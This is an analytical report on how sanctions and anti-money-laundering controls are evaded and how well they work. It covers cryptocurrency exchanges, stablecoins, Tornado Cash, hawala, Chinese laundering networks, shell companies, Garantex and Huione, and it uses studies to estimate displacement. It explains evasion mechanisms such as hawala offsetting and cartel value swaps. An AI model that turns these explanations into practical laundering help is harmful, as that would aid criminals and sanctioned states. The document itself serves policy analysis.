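SWIFT began partly because banks in Europe and the United States didn't want to depend on a competitor's network. In the early 1970s, the New York bank that later became Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Its competitors founded SWIFT in 1973, and the first message was sent in 1977. SWIFT had an easier task than a challenger would have today, because the main alternative was the public telex system, which was slow and insecure. A new network would now have to persuade thousands of banks to leave one that works well, and to switch at about the same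 time.

Dollar clearing is probably harder to replace than SWIFT. Two banks can agree to send messages another way, but a bank that handles sanctioned business over a new network may still need dollars for its other customers. The United States can then threaten it, as it did when it frightened banks away from North Korea. An alternative network is therefore likely to attract banks with little American business first, which are the banks sanctions already have the least power over. If such a network grows large enough to handle a country's ordinary trade, it could also serve customers that Western banks refuse.

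## Cryptocurrency, hawala and shell companies as evasion routes

Cryptocurrency lets people make payments without a bank. Hawala, a system of brokers who settle their debts with each other later, moves value between countries without a payment that a correspondent bank could stop. A shell company, which has no real business and exists to hold assets or hide their owner, lets someone whom banks would refuse use the banking system under another name. All three usually depend at some point on a business that could refuse service, and launderers often combine them.

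### Cryptocurrency and the exchanges

A bank can refuse to move a customer's money because it keeps the record of the balance. Bitcoin balances are recorded in a public ledger copied across thousands of computers, and anyone who holds the secret key to an address can spend the coins held there. The FATF calls an address that its owner controls directly an "unhosted wallet". When one unhosted wallet pays another, no business has a duty to identify the parties or report suspicions, so the payment avoids customer checks, monitoring and sanctions screening.

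The ledger is also permanent and public. Investigators can follow coins from one address to the next, as they move or years later, without asking a foreign government for bank records. However, they usually don't know who controls the addresses.

They can often get one from an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Few landlords or arms dealers' suppliers take bitcoin, so most criminals have to convert their coins eventually. An exchange that follows the rules holds its customers' identity documents and can freeze their balances. The FATF's standards have covered exchanges since 2018 and set much the same requirements for them as for banks, including the travel rule.

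In a July update, FATF (2026) reviewed how far countries apply these standards. Of the 149 countries assessed by April, only one complied fully, 51 complied largely, and 97 complied partly or not at all.

The percentages overstate progress since 2025 because the 2026 count covered fewer countries. The share of surveyed countries with a travel-rule law rose from 73% to 83%, but the number rose only from 85 to 91. The share that had assessed the risks of cryptocurrency rose from 76% to 86%, but the number stayed at 124. Of the 91 countries with a travel-rule law, 55 had not yet taken any supervisory action under it.

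Some countries prohibit crypto businesses instead. In the update's survey, 16 of the 21 countries with a complete ban said they had taken action against illegal operators, compared with nine of 17 a year earlier. This contradicts the update's summary, which says that countries with bans have made no progress in acting against such operators. Governments supplied the survey answers, and the FATF did not verify them.

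An exchange can also base itself in a country with weak supervision and serve customers elsewhere. Some of these offshore exchanges attract customers by asking fewer questions. They still need ordinary money, and the FATF found that some get it through accounts at licensed exchanges, where they pose as retail customers. The licensed exchange can close those accounts if it notices. Regulators have also had offshore exchanges' apps removed from app stores and restricted their access to domestic banks.

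The main drawbacks of using cryptocurrency to avoid the banks are risk and launderers' fees, since sending the coins is usually cheap. The price of bitcoin may fall before the user can sell it, and an exchange may freeze the user's coins because of something they were used for months earlier. Launderers also charge more for the proceeds of cybercrime, with a median fee of 26% in Nazzari and Favarin's American cases.

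### Stablecoins that an issuer can freeze

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency that holds a fixed value, usually one dollar. Companies issue most of the large ones and promise to redeem them. These companies can often block an address so that nobody can spend the coins in it, and some can also destroy the coins. Governments can therefore order an issuer to stop a payment between two unhosted wallets, which they cannot do with bitcoin because it has no issuer.

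Criminals have moved to stablecoins even though issuers can freeze them. In its 2025 update, FATF reported that most illicit activity on blockchains, the ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, now involves stablecoins. The choice can make sense. Suppose a trafficker keeps $1 million in stablecoins and faces a 2% chance that the issuer will freeze them. His expected loss is $20,000, and he may prefer that to holding bitcoin that could lose $100,000 in a week.

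One criminal network has tried to create a stablecoin that could not be frozen. The Huione Group, a financial conglomerate based in Cambodia, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, according to American authorities. At least $37 million of this came from North Korean hacking. The FATF reports that an outside issuer froze more than $29 million in stablecoins in a wallet linked to the group. Huione then launched its own dollar-pegged coin and advertised it as immune to freezing.

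The frozen coins were worth less than 1% of what Huione had laundered, but the loss was evidently serious enough for the group to create a replacement coin. A coin that no one can freeze is useful only if other people accept it, and holders who want real dollars must trust Huione to supply them. In October 2025 the United States cut the group off from American banks under the same law it had used against Banco Delta Asia.

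### How much of the Bybit money was frozen

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, one of the world's largest exchanges. FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea five days later and asked exchanges and other crypto businesses to block transactions from the thieves' addresses. The thieves had already spread coins across thousands of addresses on several blockchains. Fortune (2025), citing the crypto-tracing firm Chainalysis, reports that the theft made up roughly 40% of all cryptocurrency stolen that year.

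Most of the stolen coins were ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Ether has no issuing company that could freeze it wherever it went, so the authorities had to wait for the coins to reach an exchange or another business willing to help.

Bybit (2026) reports that about $48.4 million had been recovered by August 2026 and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians were holding $30.5 million frozen. If the two sums don't overlap, they come to about 5% of the theft. The FATF's 2025 text, which Comsure reproduces, put recoveries at 3.8%, or about $55 million. That is more than Bybit reported recovered a year later, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions of recovery.

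Five per cent is a poor result for the largest crypto theft on record, which was also one of the most closely watched. It is still several times the 0.1% to 1.1% that researchers estimate for criminal money in general, probably because so many people could see where the coins were. But losing 5% matters little to an actor unless it is close to running short of money. If North Korea lost 5% of the Bybit money and paid launderers 26% of the rest, it would have kept a little over $1 billion.

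Elliptic, another tracing firm, estimates that within six months the thieves had laundered more than $1 billion, meaning they had moved the coins through services meant to hide their origin. The estimate doesn't cover how many dollars the North Korean government ended up with or what it bought. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea's Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* also gives Elliptic's totals for North Korean crypto theft, which are $2 billion in 2025 and more than $6 billion to date.

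Bybit has since sued North Korea, and a federal court in Washington has issued a preliminary injunction that bars the unidentified holders of the stolen coins from moving them. An exchange that holds some of the coins will probably obey, but a North Korean hacker with the key to an unhosted wallet can ignore the order. Police have had more effect on the services that the thieves allegedly used. German authorities dismantled an exchange called eXch, and German and Swiss authorities later disrupted Cryptomixer.

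### Tornado Cash and software without an operator

Cryptomixer was a mixer, a service that tries to hide the trail of transactions on the ledger. Many users deposit coins in a common pool and later withdraw them to new addresses, so observers can't easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. If someone runs the pool on their own servers, the police can seize those servers.

Tornado Cash was harder to deal with. Its pools were smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The developers had given up the power to change or stop the most important of these, so they couldn't have turned away a thief even if a court had ordered them to.

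In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. A group of users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that smart contracts nobody can alter are not property. They could not be owned in the usual sense because no one could stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, as Crypto Valley Journal recounts.

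Congress could get around the ruling by changing the law, but sanctions on a smart contract can still only influence the people involved with it. A bank closes a sanctioned customer's account because its managers fear the penalty, whereas a smart contract has no managers and carries out the next transaction regardless.

Withdrawals from a mixer appear on the public ledger, so an exchange can see that a customer's coins came out of one, even if it can't tell who put them in. It can then refuse the coins. A mixer hides each user among all the others, so if sanctions drive away law-abiding users, it hides the remaining thieves less well.

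American prosecutors have prosecuted the developers instead. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an illegal money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025) says that the business moved more than $1 billion in dirty money. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), the judge has yet to rule on his request for an acquittal.

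The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralised finance, warned the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code someone else later misuses. The prosecutors' case is narrower because they say Storm knew he was transmitting criminal proceeds. A conviction might deter other developers from building mixers, but it would not switch off existing contracts that run without their developers.

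The FATF's standards have the same gap. They don't cover decentralised services that nobody controls, though they do cover those whose controller is hard to identify. In the 2026 survey, 44 of 142 countries said their measures against financial crime applied to decentralised finance. Only four of them required such services to have a licence or register, and only two had ever licensed or registered one.

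### Estimates of illicit cryptocurrency

In January 2026, Chainalysis estimated that illicit cryptocurrency addresses had received at least $154 billion in 2025. That is about 5% of the $3 trillion that Pol takes as the yearly income of the world's criminals, but the two figures measure different things. Much of the crypto total comes from businesses under sanctions, and some of their trade would be lawful without the sanctions.

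Chainalysis sells its tracing tools to governments and exchanges, so it has a commercial interest in showing that cryptocurrency crime is a serious problem and that it can measure it. Some of its customers, though, would probably like cryptocurrency to look clean. Its method also tends to undercount, because it can include only the addresses it has linked to crime. If a drug dealer earns cash and buys stablecoins with it, nothing on the ledger marks those coins as drug money.

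Official figures aren't a fully independent check. The FATF's 2025 update put illicit blockchain activity related to fraud and scams at about $51 billion in 2024, but Chainalysis and three other analytics companies contributed to that update. The FATF also tried to measure payments between unhosted wallets, but the companies' data differed too much to give a definitive figure. Of the 66 countries that rated the risk of these payments, 58 called it high, but only 31 of 133 countries collect any data on the size of these payments.

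### How hawala settles debts

Hawala brokers have moved money between countries since long before cryptocurrency. Suppose Amina keeps a shop in London, Bilal keeps one in Lahore, and they trust each other.

1. A nurse in London gives Amina £500 for her mother in Lahore, plus a £10 fee. Bilal pays the mother rupees worth £500 from his own till. Amina now owes Bilal £500.
2. A couple in Lahore give Bilal rupees worth £450 for their son, who is studying in London. Amina pays the son £450. She now owes Bilal only £50.
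3. By the end of the month, Amina's customers have sent £40,000 to Lahore and Bilal's have sent £37,000 to London. Amina owes Bilal £3,000, which she might settle with a bank transfer, in cash or by supplying goods.

The customers have sent a total of £77,000, but the brokers have to settle only £3,000. The nurse's banknotes never left London. No correspondent bank saw her payment, and no bank had to attach her name to it under the travel rule.

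Most people who use hawala use it lawfully. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Overview of Hawala activity* (2021) explains that it serves people who can't afford high transfer charges. An archived US Treasury page, *Hawala & Alternative Remittance Systems*, names migrants who send money home as the main lawful customers. It adds that they like the system's efficiency, anonymity and lack of a paper trail, which suit criminals too. In most countries, a hawala broker who operates without a licence or registration commits a crime, even if all his customers are honest.

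Hawala brokers charge between 0.5% and 5%, depending on the risk, and charge more for money they suspect is criminal than for ordinary remittances, according to Rizwan (2026), in *New FATF Report Flags Underground Banking, 'Digital Hawala'*, an article on the website of an identity-checking company. Even 5% is less than the median of 8% that launderers charged in the American cases. But the user has to find a broker he can trust, because he can't sue if the money doesn't arrive.

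Criminal money is harder to settle by offsetting because much of it flows one way. If Amina collected £1 million from drug dealers for their suppliers abroad and had few payments coming the other way, she would owe her partner nearly the whole sum. She would have to move cash or goods across a border, where customs officers might find them, or use a bank or a stablecoin, where a company could refuse the transfer. She would also need a record of the debt. Turkish investigators who broke up a hawala cell that financed Islamic State seized handwritten ledgers as well as about $554,000 in cash.

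### The FATF's report on underground banking

In September 2026 the FATF published a report on hawala and underground banking, the wider term for unlicensed networks that settle this way. Reuters' *Misuse of informal money-transfer networks is growing worldwide, global watchdog says* (2026) reports the FATF's warning that criminal use of these networks had become a global problem and was growing. FATF (2026) says more than 80% of the countries that reported to it named these networks among the main channels or techniques of professional money launderers.

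That percentage is a share of countries, not of money, and Rizwan reports that only 46 countries answered the questionnaires. According to Moonstone's *Underground banking becomes ‘money laundering as a service’*, a detailed summary of the report, the FATF cautions that too much goes undetected to estimate the scale reliably. It is hard to tell from such a survey whether underground banking has grown or police have become better at noticing it.

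The best evidence comes from individual networks. Dutch investigators uncovered one that moved about €500 million in eight months, or around €2 million a day, mostly for drug traffickers. At commissions of 0.5% to 5%, its operators would have earned between €2.5 million and €25 million.

Underground bankers also use ordinary finance a great deal. Customers may start a transfer from a bank account or a payment app, and brokers may settle with each other in stablecoins, which the FATF calls "digital hawala". These connections make the networks faster, but they also create transactions that banks and stablecoin issuers can see and refuse. About 80% of the countries said underground banking was combined with other methods, including shell companies, property and cryptocurrency.

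The FATF also warns against treating every hawala user as a criminal. If police shut down honest brokers and banks remain too expensive, migrants may turn to brokers who keep even fewer records.

### Chinese money-laundering networks

Underground bankers who handle drug money need customers who want to send value the other way. Chinese networks have found many such customers among people who want to move savings out of China, where the government normally limits each citizen to $50,000 of foreign currency a year.

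Suppose a Mexican cartel has $200,000 in cash in Los Angeles. A broker takes the cash and sells the dollars to a Chinese family that wants to buy a house in California. The family pays him in yuan, from one Chinese bank account to another. He uses the yuan to buy goods in China for a Mexican importer, who pays for them in pesos that go to the cartel. The cartel now has its money in Mexico, and none of the original cash has crossed a border. The family pays extra for its dollars, so the broker can charge the cartel very little.

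In August 2025 FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit, published an analysis of about 137,000 reports that banks and other firms had filed between 2020 and 2024 on suspected Chinese money-laundering networks. The reported transactions totaled about $312 billion, or roughly $62 billion a year. This total covers suspected rather than proven laundering, and it may count some money twice, because two banks can report the same money as it moves between them.

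The figure is also evidence that these networks use the banking system, since regulated firms saw all of those transactions. The broker in Los Angeles can hand over cash, but the family still needs an American bank account and a seller who will transfer the house, so American controls can interfere with the purchase. They can do little about the demand for dollars, which comes from China's limits on taking money abroad.

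European banks are exposed too. Italian authorities told the FATF about Chinese networks that used payment companies outside the EU, together with European bank accounts, to issue virtual account numbers. Payments to these numbers end up in another account, which makes it harder to see who receives the money. Rizwan reports that Europol and the British and American authorities rank the Chinese networks among the fastest-growing in money laundering.

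### Who will sell an anonymous company

A shell company gives a bank a company to check instead of a person, and the customer check fails if the bank can't find out who owns the company. Sanctions screening can fail for the same reason.

Setting up a company often costs only a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, although lawyers and stand-in directors add to that. The owner usually depends on a firm to form the company, a government registry to record it and a bank to give it an account. Any of the three could insist on knowing who the owner is.

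*Global Shell Games* (2014) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. The FATF's standards required the firms to identify their customers, and the researchers recorded whether each firm asked for certified identity documents, weaker proof or nothing.

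The researchers also sent different versions of the email to firms at random. Some supposed customers came from small, rich countries with little corruption. Others had backgrounds that should have worried any careful firm, such as government contracts in a very corrupt country or work for a charity in a place associated with terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and others offered to pay more for confidentiality. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

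Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in poor countries and in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

The researchers had not expected this, and neither had most policymakers, who saw tax havens as the main problem. A likely explanation is that the FATF and rich governments had spent years threatening the havens with blacklists while doing much less about firms at home. This fits Nazzari and Reuter's complaint that the countries that promoted the system did not adopt all of it themselves.

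Firms were no more likely to ask for documents when the email mentioned the international rules, and they asked less often when offered extra money. Customers who looked like possible terrorist financiers received fewer replies, but many firms seemed to pay little attention to obvious signs of risk. The FATF's risk-based approach assumes that firms will respond to such signs.

The experiment has limits. The researchers did not buy the companies, so a firm that didn't ask for identification in its first reply might have done so before completing the sale. A firm that didn't reply might have been suspicious or just busy. A shell company isn't much use for moving money without a bank account, so a bank could still have stopped a customer whom the formation firm accepted. The emails are also more than ten years old, and many countries have tightened their rules since.

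There is no reliable estimate of how much criminal money passes through shell companies. *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 study for the World Bank and the UN, examined 213 cases of large-scale corruption and found that 150 involved at least one company or similar legal vehicle that hid who owned the money. These were cases that investigators had uncovered, so they may not be typical.

### Ownership registers

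Governments have tried to make company ownership harder to hide by requiring companies to name their beneficial owners in a central register. A bank could then check a customer's claims about ownership against the register, and the police could look up an owner without alerting him.

The United States passed such a law in 2021 and began collecting names in January 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. The exemption removed more than 99% of the companies the law had covered. People can therefore once again form an American company without telling the federal government who owns it, though a bank that opens an account for the company must still ask.

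The European Union has kept its registers but restricted who can read them. A 2018 EU law required member states to open them to everyone. The EU's highest court struck this down in November 2022 because it found that public access interfered too much with the owners' privacy. A 2024 law gives access to the authorities, firms that must check their customers, and people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups that work on financial crime. Member states had until July 2026 to implement the access rules.

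Britain has had a public register of company owners since 2016, but for years it accepted almost anything companies entered, including obviously false names. Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025.

Verification stops people from inventing an owner, but a real person can still register as the owner on someone else's behalf. The FATF's September report describes an Indian scheme in which launderers formed shell companies with stolen or forged identity documents. A bank that finds a matching name in a register has confirmed only that the company named the same owner to the bank and the government, so it may still need to ask where the supposed owner got the money.

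## Displacement from a tightened channel to an open one

Displacement occurs when tighter controls on one channel, place or method push illicit activity to another. A launderer whose bank closes his account may take his cash to a hawala broker, and a tax evader may move his savings from Jersey to Hong Kong. Either may switch easily, or may find the move so difficult or expensive that he has to give up part of what he was doing.

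### How much moves, and at what price

Call the tightened channel A and the open one B. The displacement rate is the share of the money driven out of A that reappears in B:

D = (rise in B caused by the tightening) / (fall in A caused by the tightening)

If controls drive $10 million out of A and $7 million of it moves to B, D is 70%. D includes only the growth in B caused by the controls, because B may have been growing anyway.

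Under full displacement, all of the money moves from A to B (D is 100%), and if B is as cheap and safe as A, the controls haven't denied the criminal anything. Under partial displacement, only some of the money moves, often at a higher fee. The controls achieve a real reduction only if the total across all channels falls.

If the group that earns $100 million and needs $60 million launders everything at a fee of 8%, the median in the American cases, it has $92 million to spend, ignoring seizures. If a government then closes its channel and 70% of the money reappears in another that charges double, or 16%, the group has $70 million × 0.84 = $58.8 million. It has lost $33.2 million, or 36% of its usable funds, and is $1.2 million short of what it needs.

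The higher fee accounts for only $5.6 million of that loss. The other $27.6 million comes from the $30 million that never reappeared in B, so the size of the loss depends mostly on what happened to that money. If it is sitting in boxes because nobody will take the banknotes, the loss is real. But the group may have moved it through a third channel that nobody was watching. If that channel also charged 16%, the group has $84 million in total, and the tightening cost it $8 million. Someone who could see only A and B would calculate the same 70% in both cases.

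### Why the missing money is hard to find

Researchers can usually measure illicit activity in the tightened channel because it keeps records, but criminals often switch to a channel that keeps fewer. An agency can therefore report a large fall in the tightened channel without anyone being able to say what happened in the new one.

The US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, counted its deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains up to June 2025. Within a month of the sanctions, activity had fallen by more than 90% on all three. Weekly deposits on Ethereum, which had exceeded 3,800, later settled in the low hundreds and did not recover when the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

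The pools for the largest deposits emptied fastest, so thieves moving large sums had fewer other users to hide among. The data cover only Tornado Cash's official contracts, not copies of them, so they can't show where the users went.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* reports that average daily transactions across all of Ethereum's privacy services fell by 48%, so Tornado Cash's rivals evidently didn't absorb everyone who left. However, it also cites an estimate that about 70% of Tornado Cash's earlier volume was not illicit, and a study finding that attackers still used the service in 78% of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025. Other criminals moved to rival mixers until the authorities sanctioned or seized those too. By 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely switched from mixers to decentralised exchanges and "bridges", which move value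 from one blockchain to another.

Lawful users, who had the most to fear from breaking the law, may account for much of the 90% fall. If they stopped while the thieves carried on or moved elsewhere, the displacement rate for all users would be low even though the rate for thieves was high. To judge a control, we need the displacement rate for the people it was aimed at.

### Deposits that moved between tax havens

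The best study of displacement concerns tax evasion, where researchers could see where the money moved. At their April 2009 summit, the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) uses confidential data that central banks report to the Bank for International Settlements. The data cover the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. Johannesen and Zucman could therefore check whether French deposits in Switzerland, for example, fell after the two countries signed a treaty, compared with deposits between countries and havens that had not signed one.

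The deposits fell by about 11%, but some belonged to companies that had no reason to fear the treaties. If tax evaders owned about half, as the researchers assume, their deposits fell by about 22%. Most of the decline came at least six months after a treaty was signed.

The money mostly went to other havens. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in havens with which it had no treaty, but not in havens with which it had one. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits across all the reporting havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

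The study's estimates allow a rough calculation of D. Suppose French residents keep $100 million in havens, $10 million of it in a haven that signs a treaty with France. In the version of the model that allows for shifting, deposits there fall by about 14%, or $1.4 million, and deposits in the other havens rise by about 1.2%, or $1.1 million. Dividing the rise by the fall gives a D of roughly 80%, but the estimates are imprecise enough that full displacement is also plausible.

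Two checks make it more likely that the treaties caused the deposits to move. Havens did not tend to sign with countries whose deposits were already shrinking. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties.

The treaties were weak, which may be why most evaders left their money where it was. A government could request information only about a named person it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under all its treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

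Moving money can also expose its owner. After the French–Swiss treaty, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people proposed moving $160 million out of Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. Someone had recorded their conversations, newspapers obtained the recordings, and the money went back to France.

Johannesen and Zucman conclude that one agreement covering every haven at once would work better than a series of separate treaties. The G20 considered a haven in good standing once it had signed 12 treaties, and an evader could find out which countries the haven had not signed with.

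### Colombian banks and their borrowers

Colombia is the strongest case for a real reduction. In 2008 its financial regulator ordered every bank to build a system for detecting drug money. Enforcement became serious only in early 2010, when prosecutors began receiving many more laundering cases.

Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, in *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, used earlier cocaine seizures to estimate each municipality's exposure to drug money. They compared bank deposits in more and less exposed municipalities before and after the rules. Deposits had been growing by 9.5% a year. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, growth fell by an extra 1.2 percentage points, starting when enforcement tightened.

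To test whether the traffickers had just switched to banks in other towns, Slutzky and colleagues looked at the money that Colombian residents held in five places they considered at high risk of laundering: Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and Switzerland. It fell by about 37% relative to money held in lower-risk countries. They reasoned that traffickers who had only changed where they deposited their cash would still have been sending it abroad, and concluded that laundering had declined.

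This test has two weaknesses. In Johannesen and Zucman's data, the same five havens lost the most deposits as money from many countries moved to places such as Hong Kong, and Colombians may have been part of that wider movement. The test also can't detect drug money that stayed in cash or went through unlicensed brokers. The study is good evidence that the rules kept money out of Colombian banks, but weaker evidence that traffickers had less to spend.

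The rules also hurt people who had nothing to do with cocaine. Colombian banks collected deposits in some towns and lent the money in others, so a bank that lost deposits in a trafficking area had less to lend elsewhere. In municipalities with little or no drug activity, growth in new business loans was 9.5 percentage points lower at banks one standard deviation more exposed to drug areas. Compared with similar firms nearby, small firms that depended on the more exposed banks saw their sales fall by an extra 9.3% and their financial debt by an extra 24%. Small firms also cut jobs.

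These figures come from a working paper. In the final article, published in 2026, Slutzky and colleagues used satellite data on night-time lighting to check whether the lost business had moved to other firms or to the informal economy. They found no sign that it had.

American borrowers seem to have coped better than Colombian firms. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) found in *The Weight of Compliance* that stricter AML enforcement made small banks shrink in the counties most exposed to laundering. Large banks there expanded, and total lending did not fall relative to other counties, so lawful lending moved too, almost completely. Colombian firms may have had fewer other lenders to turn to, since five banks held more than two thirds of the banking sector's assets.

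### Garantex and Grinex

In April 2022 the United States sanctioned Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange that operated from Moscow and mainly converted roubles into crypto, for handling criminal money. Its average monthly inflows then more than doubled, according to Chainalysis data in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Sanctions that deter a bank with American business did little to restrain an exchange whose Russian customers were also losing access to Western finance.

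On 6 March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's website and froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency. But *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*, by TRM Labs, another crypto-tracing firm, shows that Garantex's managers had prepared for this. A successor, Grinex, had been registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024. By January, Garantex was moving funds into A7A5, a new stablecoin tied to the rouble. Within days of the seizure, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were advertising Grinex as a new platform with familiar functions.

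Grinex was open by mid-March, so the interruption lasted about ten days at most. Grinex credited Garantex's customers with the face value of their frozen balances in A7A5, a rouble token that few businesses without close ties to Russia would accept.

It's much harder to say how much activity failed to return. Chainalysis, quoted by the cybersecurity site The Hacker News (2025), said A7A5 volumes rose sharply after the takedown and totaled $51 billion by the end of July. These figures count the same tokens each time they change hands and include payments by Russian importers that may never have gone through Garantex. No published figures compare the two exchanges' customers or volumes before and after the seizure, so nobody can calculate D.

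In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Grinex and the company that issued A7A5. *OFAC Crypto Sanctions Hit $100B+ in Illicit Flows Through 2025* (Hiller, 2026) reports, using Chainalysis's tracker, that the total for A7A5 had passed $93 billion by January 2026. That implies an average of nearly $8 billion a month after July. The sanctions didn't stop the token, but without monthly figures we can't tell whether they slowed it.

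Grinex lasted 13 months. It suspended operations in April 2026 after hackers stole more than 1 billion roubles from its users, according to The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack*. Grinex blamed Western intelligence services, but this is unproven, and Grinex had an obvious motive to blame a powerful enemy for losing its customers' money. CryptoPotato's *Garantex Successor Grinex Collapses Days After Coordinated Wallet Exploit* reports that TokenSpot, a possible front for Garantex, went offline on the same day.

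Whoever was responsible, customers who had moved from Garantex now faced a second loss, with little hope of help from a Western court. Their alternatives may also be narrowing. The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026) reports that in October KuCoin became the third large exchange in a month to announce such restrictions.

### Huione

The Huione Group ran a payment business in Cambodia and a marketplace on Telegram, where merchants sold money laundering and other services to scammers. The marketplace held buyers' payments until sellers delivered, so criminals who didn't trust each other could trade.

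In May 2025 the American government proposed cutting Huione off from American banks. Less than two weeks later, Telegram removed the channels of Huione's marketplace, and the marketplace announced it was closing. Many merchants moved to rival Telegram markets, including Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione already owned a stake. These rivals were already open, so merchants could start again almost immediately. By the time the American ban became final in October, much of the trade it was meant to disrupt had already moved to other markets.

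The action probably did more damage to Huione than to the laundering trade it had served, because the merchants could leave more easily than the company could. A launderer needs only a new channel and some customers who remember him, but Huione's payment business needed banks, customers' deposits and a reputation for paying out, which are harder to rebuild.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the trade disappeared. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* cites two estimates of what Chinese money-laundering networks, the main merchants on such markets, handled in 2025. Chainalysis puts it at more than $16 billion and TRM at more than $100 billion. The American authorities' minimum of $4 billion for Huione averages a little over $1 billion a year. The two estimates differ by more than $80 billion, so they are too imprecise to show whether Huione's business moved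 to other markets or stopped.

### When friction is worth having

Some critics say cases like these prove that controls are futile, because criminals will always find another route. Supporters answer that controls are meant to add cost, delay and risk, which is the idea behind the "AML tax".

The critics are right about actors with plenty of money and a good substitute channel. If all the money in the worked example had moved to channels that charged 16%, the group would still have had $24 million more than it needed. But if the group had needed $90 million instead of $60 million, the doubled fee alone would have left it $6 million short, even with D at 100%.

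Delays do little harm to a channel's users unless they are frequent or badly timed. Garantex operated for almost three years between the sanctions and the seizure, and its customers then waited about ten days for a replacement, less than 1% of that period. If authorities could close each successor after a month, and each replacement took ten days to open, customers would be without service about a quarter of the time. The software company did something similar when it complained each time counterfeiters found a new bank, and many of the counterfeiters gave up. Even one short delay can hurt a thief if an exchange might freeze the stolen coins at any moment.

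Displacement exposes criminals only if the new route is riskier for them than the old one. Islamic State feared bank transfers and sent cash by courier, which put the courier within reach of the police. The Medellín cartel hired undercover officers because it was short of launderers. But a trafficker who leaves a bank for a trusted hawala broker may become harder to find.

Authorities can sometimes improve these odds by preparing for the next channel before they close the current one. Garantex's successor, Grinex, had been on a Kyrgyz company register for about three months when authorities seized Garantex, but the United States did not sanction Grinex until five months after the seizure.

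## Front companies that buy controlled goods for sanctioned states

A sanctioned government that has kept its money still has to find someone to sell it what it wants. Export controls are meant to deny it the goods themselves, such as machine tools, missile parts and advanced chips. The government usually gets around these controls by having a company in another country place the order. Some goods nearly always get through, so a better test of the controls is how much more the government pays, how long it waits, and whether it has to settle for something worse.

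### Licences, declarations and re-export

An export control forbids companies to send certain goods to certain countries or customers without a licence. Many controlled goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A precision machine tool can shape parts for a car or a missile, so the seller needs to know who will use it. The buyer normally signs an end-user declaration of who will use the goods, where, and for what purpose.

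Export controls would achieve little if they applied only to the first shipment abroad. American rules also cover re-export, in which a buyer sends the goods on to another country, and can cover resale within a country. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the rules also apply to some goods made entirely abroad with American technology. A Malaysian company may therefore need an American licence to send a server to China.

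A seller can break some of these rules without knowing it, for example by shipping to a company on the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign buyers. Breaking other rules requires "knowledge", which includes being aware of a high probability that something is wrong. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty, the first based on this wider meaning. A signed declaration therefore doesn't protect a seller who ignores obvious warning signs. One such sign in the American government's guidance on AI chips is a data centre that can't show it has the electricity and cooling to run the chips.

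### The companies between buyer and seller

A procurement network usually has a hidden customer, a manufacturer, a freight forwarder, and a trading company in a third country that acts as the front. The front company gives the manufacturer a plausible buyer in a country where the sale needs no licence, and the forwarder then arranges transport onward. The manufacturer may see only an ordinary sale, and the forwarder only boxes and paperwork. If the front company's ownership is anonymous, checking its name against a blacklist won't help.

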